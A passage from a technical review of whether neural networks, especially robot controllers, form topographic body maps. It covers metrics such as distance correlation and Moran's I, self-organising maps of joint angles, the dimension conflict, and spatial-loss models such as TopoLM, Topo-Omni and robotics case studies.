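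Shuffling the units into the rows 3, 6, 1; 8, 4, 9; and 2, 5, 7 lowers the correlation to 0.04. Units 1 and 9, which have opposite preferences, are now side by side, while units 1 and 2 are in opposite corners. The average correlation over all arrangements is zero, but on a grid this small, a single shuffle can give a value far from zero. For example, the rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8 give −0.33.

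Decoding is unaffected. Let each unit's response to a joint fall in a straight line from 1 at its preferred angle to 0 at 45° away, and multiply the responses for the two joints. With the shoulder at 30° and the elbow at 60°, units 2, 3, 5 and 6 respond with 2/9, 1/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and the rest are silent. Weighting each unit's preferred elbow angle by its response gives

45 × 2/9 + 90 × 1/9 + 45 × 4/9 + 90 × 2/9 = 60°,

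and the same sum for the shoulder gives 30°. In grid order the four active units form a compact block in one corner. After the shuffle, two are in the top row and two in the bottom row, but the readout adds up the same products and gets the same answer. It is exact for every posture in the range, in either arrangement.

The choice of variable also matters. If a researcher leaves the units in grid order but measures tuning distance by where the hand would be in each preferred posture, the correlation is 0.56. A perfect map of joint angles would therefore look like a fairly good map of hand position, and a researcher who tests only one of the two variables could easily misidentify what is mapped.

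### Other measures

Moran's I is a common alternative. It takes one value per unit, such as the preferred elbow angle, and measures whether neighbours have similar values. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, give it as

I = (N/W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where N is the number of units, wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the wᵢⱼ. Values near 1 mean strong clustering, and shuffled maps average −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero for a large layer.

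Topographic error is a measure from work on self-organising maps. It is the share of inputs whose two best-matching units are not neighbours on the grid, so lower is better. It detects local breaks in a map but reveals little about its overall layout.

The table compares the two arrangements. Diagonal units count as neighbours in Moran's I, but only units that share a side count as neighbours in topographic error. Topographic error also assumes that postures are spread evenly over the range.

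| Measure | Grid order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation (joint angles) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Moran's I (elbow angle) | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Topographic error | 0% | 69% |
| Decoding error | 0° | 0° |

A perfect gradient gets a Moran's I of only 0.30 here, because the grid is tiny and a third of the units have exactly the mean value. Scores are therefore hard to compare between grids of different sizes, and each needs to be judged against shuffled versions of its own grid. If the map is of body parts rather than angles, the neighbourhood agreement score may be more suitable. It is the share of a unit's neighbours that fall in the same tuning category as the unit, and Truong and Hasson (2025) use it in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity*.

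Smoothing a network's activations can make its units look more spatially organized than they are. Rathi and colleagues trained a language model with a penalty that made nearby units respond alike, and compared it with an ordinary model. On a contrast between verbs and nouns, the ordinary model had a Moran's I of 0.11. When they blurred its activations to imitate a brain scan, the score rose to 0.60, higher than the specially trained model's 0.48 before blurring. They also warn against blanking out weak values before calculating the score, because the blank areas count as patches of identical units. A study that blurs a controller's activations must also blur the shuffled versions used for comparison.

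### The trap of arranging units afterwards

A researcher could record the nine shuffled units and group those that respond alike. This would restore the 3 by 3 grid and return r to 1.00. The picture would be smooth even though the network had not changed.

Methods of this kind are useful for inspecting trained networks. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, arrange the units of trained image classifiers so that units with similar activity lie close together, then colour them like a map of brain activity. They use the pictures to look for errors in a network and its data, and state that such networks have no layout of their own. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, also note that rearranging a trained network does not change its representations.

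The layout procedure searches for an arrangement with a high score, so the resulting smoothness should not be treated as a finding, even if it passes the shuffle test. A thousand random numbers would also pass once sorted. Working out the layout from one set of postures and testing it on another is better, but success would show only that the units' tuning is stable. Gaps in the picture might reveal separate groups of units, but they can also be misleading, because Krug and colleagues' preferred method spreads the units evenly to remove them.

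Positions count as evidence only if they were fixed before anyone looked at the tuning and could have influenced the network through its wiring, input or training. A network trained with a spatial penalty meets this condition, so its order is real. But a high score is not much of a discovery if the penalty rewarded what the score measures. Truong and Hasson object on these grounds to penalties that match similarity to distance across the whole grid, because successful training then guarantees local clusters. If the penalty did not specify which variable to map, finding out which one the network maps is more informative.

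### Claims that do not need neighbours

Several weaker claims about the body make sense even in a layer whose units have no positions. One is that the controller has body-part modules, such as one group of units for the wrist and another for the elbow. Researchers could identify these groups by their tuning or connections, then silence one and see which joint's movements suffer. Reordering the units does not affect this claim. Rotating the residual stream, however, would spread each group over all the coordinates, so there it is safer to speak of groups of directions than of units.

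Units might also have ordered tuning, meaning that their preferred angles cover a joint's range and units with neighboring preferred angles have overlapping responses. The 91 elbow units from the opening section had this property before and after their shuffle. The pair of cosine and sine units described there can carry the same information without ordered tuning, so it is not inevitable. Ordered tuning meets every requirement for a map except the arrangement of the units. The features of a sparse autoencoder could also have it, although their order in the dictionary is as arbitrary as the order of units.

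The shape that activations trace as a joint moves stays the same when the units are reordered or the activation space is rotated. But the same computation can produce different shapes. Suppose two ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, respond as the cosine and sine of an elbow angle between 0° and 90°. Plotted against each other, their activations trace a quarter of a circle. Doubling one unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights stretches the curve into a quarter of an ellipse without changing the network's output.

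*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function yet have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. In networks with one hidden layer and more units than they need, rescaling units, duplicating them or adding ones that cancel out can drastically change this geometry without changing the function. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights makes the geometry unique, and ordinary training often mildly favours small weights. A shape measured in one trained controller therefore describes that controller, and finding it in others trained from different random starts would be a reason to think it more general.

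## Can a flat map of posture be learned at all?

One way to build a body map into a network is to give its units positions before training and train neighbours to respond alike. Several groups have done this with joint angles or movements recorded from robots and people. Their networks arrange postures or movements on a grid but output no motor commands. They are still a useful test, because if a sheet of units cannot hold an orderly map of an arm even under a training method designed to produce one, there is little reason to expect such a map in a controller that learned only to act.

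A flat map can easily represent the positions of two joints, but a map of a whole arm has to break somewhere, repeat itself or leave something out.

### How a self-organising map learns

Most of this work uses the self-organising map (SOM), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. A SOM is a grid of units in which each unit i stores a list of weights wᵢ, one for each input. When the inputs are joint angles, a unit's weights amount to a posture. Training adjusts these stored postures in four steps:

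1. Give every unit a starting posture, often a random one.
2. Take a posture x from the data and find the unit whose weights are closest to it. This is the best-matching unit.
3. Move that unit's weights towards x, and move the weights of its neighbours on the grid in the same direction by smaller amounts.
4. Repeat with other postures while gradually shrinking the neighbourhood, and usually the size of the moves as well.

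The formula for step 3 is

wᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ(t) + α(t) hᵢ(t) [x(t) − wᵢ(t)], with hᵢ(t) = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ(t)²).

Here α is the learning rate, dᵢ is the grid distance between unit i and the best-matching unit, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.

Suppose three units in a row store the postures (40°, 50°), (10°, 80°) and (80°, 10°), with the shoulder angle given first. The next posture in the data is (50°, 60°). The first unit is closest. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, it moves halfway to the input, to (45°, 55°). The second unit has h = 0.61 and moves to about (22°, 74°). The third has h = 0.14 and moves only to about (78°, 13°).

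After many such steps, nearby units store similar postures because they have been adjusted toward the same inputs. The neighbourhood starts wide, which puts the whole grid in rough order, and later narrows, which lets each unit store its own posture.

The update rule itself makes neighbouring units alike, so the interesting result is which variables become ordered across the whole map and what happens to the others.

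### Adding a third joint

When two joints vary freely, a square grid can place every pair of neighbouring postures side by side. In the earlier example of nine units and a two-joint arm, 12 pairs of postures differ by a single 45° step of one joint, and all 12 fit. Adding a wrist with the same three angles gives 27 postures and 54 such pairs. But n squares on a flat grid can share at most 2n − 2√n sides, rounded down, which is 43 for 27 squares. At least 11 pairs of neighbouring postures therefore cannot be side by side in any arrangement.

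| Joints (three angles each) | Postures | Pairs one step apart | Most pairs that can touch on a flat grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 | 43 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 10,206 | 4,280 |

For an arm with seven joints, a flat grid can keep at most 42% of the pairs together.

With three joint angles as coordinates in space, the postures exactly 10° from some middle posture form a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane puts some pair of opposite points in the same place. A flat layout without breaks must therefore give one location to two postures that are 20° apart, however fine its grid.

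*General Riemannian SOM* (2015) calls this the dimension conflict and describes how a SOM's grid responds by folding through the input space, like a sheet of paper crumpled to fill a box. Points that are close on the paper stay close in the box, but points that touch across a fold can be far apart on the paper. In the same way, two similar postures can land on distant units.

The 27 postures show what a fold looks like. Make three copies of the shoulder-and-elbow grid, one for each wrist angle, and place them side by side with the middle copy reversed. The shoulder angle rises from row to row as before, and the nine columns are as follows:

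| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elbow** | 0° | 45° | 90° | 90° | 45° | 0° | 0° | 45° | 90° |
| **Wrist** | 0° | 0° | 0° | 45° | 45° | 45° | 90° | 90° | 90° |

This layout keeps 42 of the 54 pairs together, one short of the limit, and every unit resembles the units next to it. But each elbow angle appears in three places. Turning the wrist from 0° to 45° moves the activity one column, from 3 to 4, when the elbow is at 90°, but five columns, from 1 to 6, when the elbow is straight. The alternative is to keep only nine units and ignore the wrist, which avoids the jumps but makes the wrist angle impossible to read.

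Checking only whether neighbours on the grid are alike would miss a fold. The topographic product can detect one by comparing distances on the grid with distances between the units' weights. According to *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020), a negative value means that the grid has too few dimensions for the data. Changing the grid can help a little. *Randomized Self Organizing Map* (2020) scatters the units irregularly over the sheet, which introduces random breaks and lets the map organise more flexibly, but the sheet is still flat.

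How well a flat map can represent an arm's postures depends on how many independent directions they vary in, and there can be far fewer of these than joints. If seven joints always moved in fixed proportion, their postures would lie on a single line, and one row of units could map them. How well the map works therefore depends partly on which movements the arm has made.

### Robot postures on a grid

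In *The encoding of proprioceptive inputs in the brain*, Hoffmann and Bednárová (2016) trained a 5 by 5 grid of units directly on ten joint angles from a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot. For 20 minutes, the robot moved its left hand to random points in a 20 by 15 by 15 cm box in front of its face and followed the hand with its eyes. Every unit received all ten angles, so each unit learned a complete posture of the arm and head.

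When the 25 learned postures were drawn in their grid positions, some neighbours looked alike. This picture is the main evidence for order, because the reported score, quantisation error, doesn't measure how the units are arranged. It is the average distance between an input and the weights of its best-matching unit, so it measures how well the units cover the data.

Hoffmann and Bednárová also tried a more brain-like input, in which a population of simulated neurons with different preferred angles encoded each joint. Every version of this scored worse than the plain joint angles, and adding more neurons per joint lowered the score further. This happens because the update rule blends a unit's weights with the input. Blending the population's response to 20° with its response to 60° can give two low bumps of activity instead of one bump at 40°, and no real angle produces that pattern.

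A SOM also cannot reproduce all the kinds of neuron found in the monkey's somatosensory cortex. Some of these neurons respond to a particular posture of the hand, while others fire faster as one or several fingers move further in one direction. Hoffmann and Bednárová note that their map can form only the first kind, because each unit stands for one point in the space of postures.

They regard the all-to-all connections as a mistake because these require a flat grid to preserve similarities among postures of ten joints. The postures may have varied mainly in about three dimensions rather than ten, since the hand's target had only three coordinates and software chose the joint angles needed to reach it. That would still be one more dimension than a flat grid has.

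Their proposed remedy was to let each unit receive input from only some of the joints, as neurons in the somatosensory cortex seem to. Gama and Hoffmann (2019), in *The homunculus for proprioception*, tested this on Nao, a small humanoid robot. They recorded 3,216 postures in which the robot touched its face with its right hand, and described each by seven angles, two each for the head, shoulder and elbow and one for the wrist. They state that an all-to-all map cannot preserve the neighbourhoods in such data. They base this on the dimension argument and the iCub study, and report no new measurement of the failure.

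Gama and Hoffmann's map had 16 units in a 4 by 4 hexagonal grid. Four partly overlapping receptive fields determined which joints each unit could receive input from, so that different regions of the grid served the head, shoulder, elbow and wrist. They judged the map by the weight between each joint and each unit. In regions that served two angles of one body part, each unit favoured one angle after learning, although most had high weights for both. Two units learned to represent the wrist, and another had a negative weight for it. Where receptive fields overlapped, units had about equal weights for all their joints.

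The distances between the units' weights also reflected the robot's movements. The shoulder and elbow clusters were about half as far from each other as from the head or wrist clusters, which suggests that the shoulder and elbow moved together in the data.

Restricting the connections gave the network a rough map of body parts, but the designers supplied most of that map by deciding which part of the grid could receive input from which joint. Training added preferences within each part. The network had too few units to show whether elbow angles would be arranged in order across the elbow's patch, and Gama and Hoffmann call their results "highly preliminary". Restricting the connections still makes sense, because a patch that serves two joints has only two dimensions to fit and so could be orderly inside. The drawback is that no single patch represents the whole posture, and similar postures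 of the whole arm need not have similar representations in any one place.

Touch sensors are much easier to map because skin is itself a surface, and any small piece of it is nearly flat. In earlier work that Gama and Hoffmann describe, Hoffmann and other colleagues mapped 1,928 touch sensors on a humanoid onto a grid of 7 by 24 units. But a curved skin can be flattened in many ways, so the team restricted the connections to steer the map towards the layout found in the cortex. Albini, Kaboli and colleagues (2025), in *Representing Data in Robotic Tactile Perception*, compare such arrangements of touch data with the brain's somatotopic map but call the relation weak, because roboticists choose them mainly to suit their software.

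### Fitting movements onto a model cortex

In *Possible Origins of the Complex Topographic Organization of Motor Cortex*, Aflalo and Graziano used a 36-by-20-unit SOM to test their 2006 proposal that a similar squeeze makes the motor cortex look disorderly. Each unit stored a movement as 18 numbers. Ten gave how much each body part was involved, three gave the hand's position relative to the mouth, and five gave the type of action: bringing the hand to the mouth, defending the body, handling objects, reaching or climbing. A typical reach involved the hand, arm and torso and ended with the hand 16 cm in front of the mouth and 7 cm below it.

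The grid began with an ordered map of body parts copied from the monkey's motor cortex, but hand positions and actions were in no order. Aflalo and Graziano then trained it on 12,800 movements, using a version of the algorithm that uses all the data at every step. Over 2,000 steps, the width of the neighbourhood fell from half the size of the grid to a single unit. They made the body-part weights change 30% more slowly than the rest, because otherwise the foot or tongue could end up at the wrong end of the map.

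The trained map showed all the compromises that the dimension argument predicts. The body parts came to overlap, and the hand split into separate regions for handling objects, reaching, and bringing the hand to the mouth. The height of the hand varied fairly smoothly over much of the sheet, though high positions had a second region in the climbing zone. Its sideways position changed in one direction and then reversed, as the elbow angle does in the folded grid. Its forward distance formed local clumps with no overall order.

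Monkeys show much the same pattern. They have three main hand areas in these parts of the cortex. In Graziano's stimulation experiments, the height of the hand was mapped most clearly, its sideways position was mapped less clearly, and its forward distance had no consistent layout.

The match is impressive but not independent of the monkey data. Aflalo and Graziano took the five types of action and many of their hand positions from their own stimulation experiments. They attribute the three hand regions to the hand's role in three types of action, and the arrangement of the action zones to the body map they supplied at the start. The map of height probably has a similar origin, since movements that raise the hand to the mouth also involve the mouth, which already had a place on the sheet. The model therefore shows that competition for space on a sheet is enough to produce the observed kind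 of disorder, but it is weaker evidence that this competition occurs in the brain.

The map was also stable. Moving the typical hand positions by 5 cm, doubling their spread or changing the mix of movements by 20% usually left the layout almost the same, although in one variant the climbing and reaching zones moved. Aflalo and Graziano see this as a difference from real monkeys, whose maps vary more between animals. Real motor maps may depend on more factors than the three in the model.

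None of the 18 numbers is a joint angle, so two arm postures with the hand in the same place would give the network identical input. The model therefore deals with hand location and kind of action, and does not establish whether arm postures could be arranged on a sheet.

### A map learned from people cooking

The topographic autoencoder of Grogan and colleagues works more directly with the joints. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here the code is a sheet of 80 by 80 units, each of which either fires or stays silent. The input is nine numbers, the angular velocities of the shoulder, elbow and wrist about three axes each. A hidden layer of 500 units uses them to set each sheet unit's probability of firing, and a linear decoder reconstructs the velocities from the units that fire.

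Many units can fire at once, whereas a SOM picks a single winner for each input. The order comes from an extra term in the training loss. For two units p and q a distance d apart on the sheet, Grogan and colleagues define a lateral interaction

ψ(p, q) = (1 − d²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²),

and train the network to minimise

L = reconstruction error + D_KL − γ Σ ψ(p, q) z_p z_q.

The D_KL term keeps firing sparse, with around 1% of the units active. In the last term, z is 1 for a unit that fires and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all pairs of units, and γ sets the term's weight. With σ = 2, ψ is 0.77 for adjacent units, crosses zero at a distance of about 2.8, reaches −0.14 at a distance of 4 and almost vanishes by 8. The loss therefore falls when close neighbours fire together and rises when units a few steps apart do. ψ is called a "Mexican hat" because its curve has a central peak and a surrounding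 dip.

The training data came from 18 people who each wore a motion-capture suit while making and eating an omelette in a kitchen. The team then fed the network human reaching movements across a horizontal surface and compared its units with 383 neurons recorded from area 2 of the somatosensory cortex in three monkeys doing a similar task.

The model's units and the monkeys' neurons both had preferred directions, the directions of hand movement that made them most active. These clustered along an axis pointing away from the chest and a little to the left, with a mean of 97° in the model and 115° in the monkeys. When the team trained the network only on flat reaches, the mean was 49°. The shape of the units' tuning was also closest to that of the monkeys' neurons when the network had both the kitchen data and the lateral term. The model's distributions of preferred direction and tuning shape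 still differed significantly from the monkeys'.

The evidence about layout comes from electrodes that picked up more than one neuron. Neurons on the same electrode tended to prefer similar directions. With σ = 2, the team could not distinguish the distribution of differences in preferred direction between the model's nearby units from the real one, but with σ = 1 or σ = 3 it could. The team chose σ = 2 because it fitted this comparison best, so the match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The evidence for the Mexican-hat shape of the interaction is stronger, because none of the alternatives matched the recordings at any width the team tried.

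The detailed map is still only a prediction. It has blobs of units with similar preferred directions, joined by zones where the direction changes smoothly and interrupted by small "pinwheels", points where all the directions meet. The electrodes were 0.4 mm apart, too far to reveal this pattern. Alonso and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in mice and found no obvious arrangement of preferred directions. This does not support the prediction, but mice are a weak test of a model trained on human arms. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) reports similar pinwheels in a vision model whose training balances smoothness against telling inputs apart. Pinwheels may therefore result more from arranging directions on a sheet than from anything specific to arms.

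Another untested prediction is that few neurons encode a single joint. No unit in the model did, and many responded to joints as far apart as the shoulder and wrist. The map still had clusters of units that were more sensitive to one joint than to the others.

The lateral term explains part of the order, and the statistics of movement explain another part. When the team shuffled the movement data before training, a weaker pattern remained. The order made no measurable difference to the code, since none of the lateral interactions they tried significantly changed how accurately the network reconstructed its input. (They had set γ low enough to avoid harming the reconstruction. At high values, a few neighbouring units dominated the activity and the reconstruction suffered.)

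The main limitation for a map of posture is that the network's inputs were velocities. An arm held still at any angle gives nine zeros, so the network could not represent where the arm was. It is also unclear whether it mapped hand movement or joint movement. The map was ordered by hand direction even though the network received no hand coordinates, but a smooth map of joint velocities could produce the same order. In the flat reaches used to measure it, two combinations of joint velocities accounted for over 95% of the variation, compared with about half in the kitchen, so a smooth map of joint velocities would also look like a smooth map of hand direction.

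### Separate maps for the arm and the hand

Dividing the body between maps can also ease the dimension problem. In *Motion Primitive Discovery in a Humanoid Robot via Self-Organising Maps*, Gregor and Farkaš (2026) trained one SOM for the arm and another for the hand of NICO, a humanoid robot. In simulation, the robot performed seven actions, such as picking, eating, pushing and waving, with 14 objects over 4,200 trials. They averaged the data over half-second windows before training.

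The arm map received 13 numbers: six joint velocities, the hand's velocity in three directions, and four numbers for the palm's orientation. Gregor and Farkaš left out the absolute joint positions because these depend on where the object is and would not carry over to other locations. The arm map is therefore mostly a map of movement, like the autoencoder's, and only the palm's orientation indicates posture. The hand map received nine numbers, including how far the hand was open, some finger positions and the speeds of the finger joints.

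They measured each map's utilisation, the share of units that were the best match for at least one training sample, and its purity. A unit's purity is the share of its samples that carry its most common label, and a map's purity is the average over its active units. The labels were the phase of the movement (27 phases, such as closing the hand), the action and the type of grasp.

| Map | Grid | Utilisation | Phase purity | Action purity | Grasp purity |
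|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 35 × 35 | 90.0% | 73.9% | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| Hand | 18 × 18 | 51.5% | 76.1% | 72.9% | 97.2% |

The arm map used nearly all of its sheet. Phases when the arm approached an object lay mostly on the left and later phases mostly on the right, although the map received no information about time. In one eating trial, the best-matching unit followed a smooth path from left to right and visited 46 units in 68 steps. This is close to the travelling patch of activity that a topographic map should produce, but the patch follows the course of an action rather than the angle of a joint.

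Almost half of the hand map's units were never a best match. The robot's software drives all 13 finger joints with four numbers and produces only about six distinct hand poses, so the map had no continuous range of postures to put in order. The poses formed islands on the grid, with unused units between them. The grasp purity of 97.2% is high partly because six well-separated poses are easy to tell apart.

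Utilisation and purity, like quantisation error, do not measure topographic order. The evidence for order comes from the coloured pictures of the two grids, which show large coherent zones, and from the path of the eating trial. A topographic product, or a distance correlation compared against shuffled grids, would have quantified it.

Gregor and Farkaš used the maps to recognise movements. At each moment, a second network received the weights of the two best-matching units and classified the current phase of the movement with 93.9% accuracy. It did not receive the units' positions on their grids, so shuffling the units within each map after training would not have changed its accuracy.

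## Do body maps appear in networks whose units have positions?

A self-organising map can arrange postures or movements in partial order on a sheet, but it does not control anything. A stricter test is to give positions to the units of a network that acts, or that predicts the effects of actions, and see whether a map of the body forms. Researchers have given positions to the units of vision, hearing and language models, and units with similar responses clustered together. Nobody seems to have done the same with a robot controller. The closest systems have body-related layouts, but those layouts came from the designers or the camera.

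### Giving units a place on a sheet

Reordering the units of an ordinary layer leaves its function unchanged, so training does not favor placing similar units side by side. Researchers change this by assigning each unit a position and adding a term to the training loss that depends on those positions.

One such term is a wiring-cost loss, which penalises long connections. According to *Beyond topography* (2025), Jacobs and Jordan introduced one in 1992 that penalised each weight in proportion to the distance between the units it joined, and adjacent units in their small networks developed similar tuning. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) applies the idea in three dimensions, to networks of 100 units evenly spaced in a box.

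Today, a smoothness loss, which is lower when nearby units are alike, is more common than a penalty on wiring length. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) explains that units with similar responses should sit close together to keep wiring short, so similarity between nearby units can be used as a proxy for wiring length.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, use a smoothness loss that is easy to follow. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between the responses of units i and j over a batch of videos, and let their closeness on the sheet be

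dᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance between i and j).

The spatial loss is then

L_spatial = ½ [1 − corr(rᵢⱼ, dᵢⱼ)],

where the correlation runs over all pairs of units in a small neighbourhood. The team averages this over 100 random neighbourhoods at each training step and minimises L_task + αL_spatial, with α = 20.

Suppose three units in a row prefer elbow angles of 20°, 40° and 60°, and that the responses of two units correlate at 0.8 if their preferred angles differ by 20° and at 0.2 if they differ by 40°. In this order, the similarity of two units' responses correlates perfectly with their closeness in the row, and the spatial loss is 0. If the last two units swap places, that correlation drops to −0.5 and the spatial loss rises to 0.75. The task loss is the same for both orders, so the total loss is lower when the units are in order of angle.

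The loss rewards much the same property that the distance-correlation test for maps measures, but it does not specify which variable the units should map. The informative result is therefore which variables end up ordered across the units' positions.

### Maps for sight, sound and language

AlKhamissi and colleagues started from a pretrained model that handles video, sound and text. After each layer, they inserted a matrix that spreads the activations over a sheet, then an approximate inverse that returns them to the model. The sheets join into one surface, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them. They then fine-tuned this model, Topo-Omni, on 4,364 videos, using the original model's captions as targets to preserve its abilities.

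Units that responded most strongly to faces, scenes, bodies or written words formed clusters. Part of the vision area developed smooth maps of position in the visual field, and the hearing area developed a map of sound frequency. The language area had separate clusters for sentences, arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs. When the team suppressed the most face-selective tenth of the units in the vision area, the model could hardly identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects. Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test that combines images, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for a version fine-tuned without the spatial loss.

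That second version also matched human response profiles in visual areas about as well as Topo-Omni did, so the spatial loss seems to have affected the location of the selective units more than what they responded to.

Deb and colleagues smooth the weights instead of the responses. They arrange a layer's units on a sheet C, with each unit's incoming weights stacked at its position, and make a blurred copy C′ by shrinking the sheet threefold and enlarging it again. Their loss is

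L_topo = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · C′ᵢ) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖C′ᵢ‖),

where Cᵢ and C′ᵢ are matching slices of the two stacks. Blurring changes little when neighbours already have similar weights, so smooth sheets have a lower loss. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* uses a related penalty on differences between neighbouring weights in a vision network.

Deb and colleagues trained image classifiers they call TopoNets. In these, selectivity for faces and for bodies had similar layouts, and scenes were represented elsewhere. In a small language model, units clustered by how they combined information over a stretch of text. Smoothing reduced one image classifier's performance by 3% at a moderate setting and another's by 25% at the strongest. The language models performed about as well as their ordinary counterparts.

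### What robotics has tried instead

As of December 2026, no published robot controller seems to have been trained with a smoothness loss. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention motor processing only as a future extension. Grogan and colleagues trained a topographic autoencoder on arm movements with a similar loss term, but it did not output commands. There is no obvious technical barrier to training such a controller, because Topo-Omni's method adds a sheet to an existing transformer, and VLAs contain transformers.

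The nearest experiment uses a wiring-cost loss on agents without bodies. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small networks to move through grid worlds, for example to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. The network received the coordinates of nearby things and chose a direction in which to step. Its wiring cost was

L_cc = λ Σ log[(dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ| + 1],

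where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, λ sets the strength of the penalty and dₛ adjusts how much length matters. At intervals during training, the team also swapped the positions of units within a layer wherever this lowered the cost.

In a three-dimensional grid, the inputs for each axis lined up with the actions along the same axis. The networks also separated into modules, and disabling one module in one network reduced up-and-down moves by 95%. But at the point where modules emerged, the agents' returns had fallen by 11% to 13% in two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in a task with keys.

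The alignment came from training, since nobody specified which inputs belonged with which actions. However, it is organized by direction of travel, and the agents had no joints. A map for an arm would probably be less cleanly separated, because moving the hand in a straight line usually takes several joints at once.

Roboticists gave controllers body-like layouts much earlier, using an evolutionary method called HyperNEAT. In HyperNEAT, a second network computes the weight of every connection from the positions of the two units it joins, so the layout affects the controller. *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014) describes a six-legged robot's controller, whose units are arranged to match the robot's body. The controller receives the angles it last requested for 12 leg joints and outputs new ones. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning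 Tasks?* (2025) matches the positions of sensor and motor units to the directions around a simple robot but places the hidden units arbitrarily. In both cases, the researchers chose the body layout.

In 2009, Clune, Ofria and Pennock tested whether the choice of layout matters. They evolved walking controllers for a simulated four-legged robot with several layouts, including random ones. The layout substantially affected the quality and type of gait. But HyperNEAT did better than a method that encodes each weight separately even when the layout was random, so part of its advantage did not come from the layout's resemblance to the body. Random layouts are also the relevant control for the three newer systems below.

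### An arm in picture coordinates

Nunley (2026), in *Neural Fields as World Models*, built a network that predicts the next camera image, given the current motor commands. The network is a world model, meaning it simulates the effects of actions, so a separate policy network can learn by practising in the simulation. The images show a flat two-joint arm and a falling ball.

The network has 32 channels, each a full map of the 120-by-45-pixel picture. At every step, a 7-by-7 filter lets each location influence only nearby locations. Each joint has two commands: a reciprocal command, which shifts the angle towards which the muscles pull the joint, and a co-contraction command, which tightens opposing muscles and makes the joint stiffer. Each of these four commands multiplies the activity of one channel:

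hᵢ(t + 1) = mᵢ · h̃ᵢ(t + 1),

where mᵢ is the command and h̃ᵢ is the channel's activity after the ordinary update. Such a channel is "motor-gated": when its command is zero, it is silent.

Nunley trained the network on random arm movements without labelling which pixels belonged to the arm. The next step was to compare each gated channel's activity over the arm with its activity over the ball:

selectivity = (motor_arm / motor_ball) / (recon_arm / recon_ball).

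The "recon" terms measure activity in the predicted picture and correct for how strongly the arm and ball appear there. For example, if a channel is three times as active over the arm as over the ball, and the predicted picture is 1.5 times as active over the arm as over the ball, the selectivity is 3 / 1.5 = 2. A value of 1 means no preference.

The reciprocal channels had a median selectivity of 2.18 at the shoulder and 1.50 at the elbow (p = 0.002 for both). The co-contraction channels had no significant preference for the arm (p = 0.16 and 0.96). This makes sense because co-contraction stiffens a joint, which hardly changes the image.

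The measure compares the arm with the ball, so it does not show whether the shoulder channel responds more to the upper arm and the elbow channel more to the forearm. It is therefore not evidence that body parts are in order. The ordered layout within the channels is that of the picture, so activity over the arm would shift if the camera moved, as it would across a VLA's image patches.

Nunley built in the picture layout, the local connections and the pairing of commands with channels. The concentration of activity on the arm emerged, but even that may follow fairly directly from the design. Nunley considers the objection that a gated channel will represent whatever moves with its command, and replies that neither gating nor local connections guarantee successful prediction, so the claim is only that arm selectivity appears when prediction succeeds. This is reasonable, but it leaves much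 of the objection unanswered, because the arm is the part of the picture that the commands move.

The spatial design as a whole seems useful. Policies trained in the neural field caught the ball in 81.5% of episodes when moved to the true physics simulation. Policies trained in a conventional world model, which compresses each picture into 32 numbers, caught it in 46.0%, and policies trained on the true physics caught it in 89.0%. Local connections probably contributed, since they limit how far a predicted object can jump in one step. In a simpler task with only a ball, the predicted ball jumped more than 3 pixels in 15.4% of the conventional model's sequences and in none of the neural field's.

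But the two models also differ in size and training procedure, and Nunley suggests that other networks with a spatial layout might do as well. The comparison does not isolate the layout's effect or test whether the arm-selective channels helped.

### A body-shaped grid for a lunar lander

*BraiNCA* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2026) used a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all run the same small network and exchange messages with nearby cells. One of its tasks was LunarLander, a simulation in which a controller tries to land a spacecraft on a pad by choosing when to fire the left, right or main engine and when to do nothing.

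All 256 cells receive the lander's position, speed, tilt and leg contacts. The grid has four zones of 8 by 8 cells, one for each action, and the cells in a zone together determine how likely its action is. In the standard version, the zones are the quarters of a square. In the other version, they form a T. Pio-Lopez and colleagues chose this shape to mirror the lander's layout, and they compare it to the somatotopic organisation of motor cortex.

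The T raised the success rate from 84.3% to 88.4% (p = 0.001), with about 1,300 training runs for each version. The success rate is the share of runs in which the controller reached a reward of 260 on an evaluation flight within 10,000 training episodes, not the rate of safe landing. The T also slightly shortened the average time to success, from 5,248 to 5,018 episodes.

The designers built in the entire map by drawing the T and assigning an action to each part of it. The results concern success and learning speed, so they do not show whether any order emerged among the cells inside a zone.

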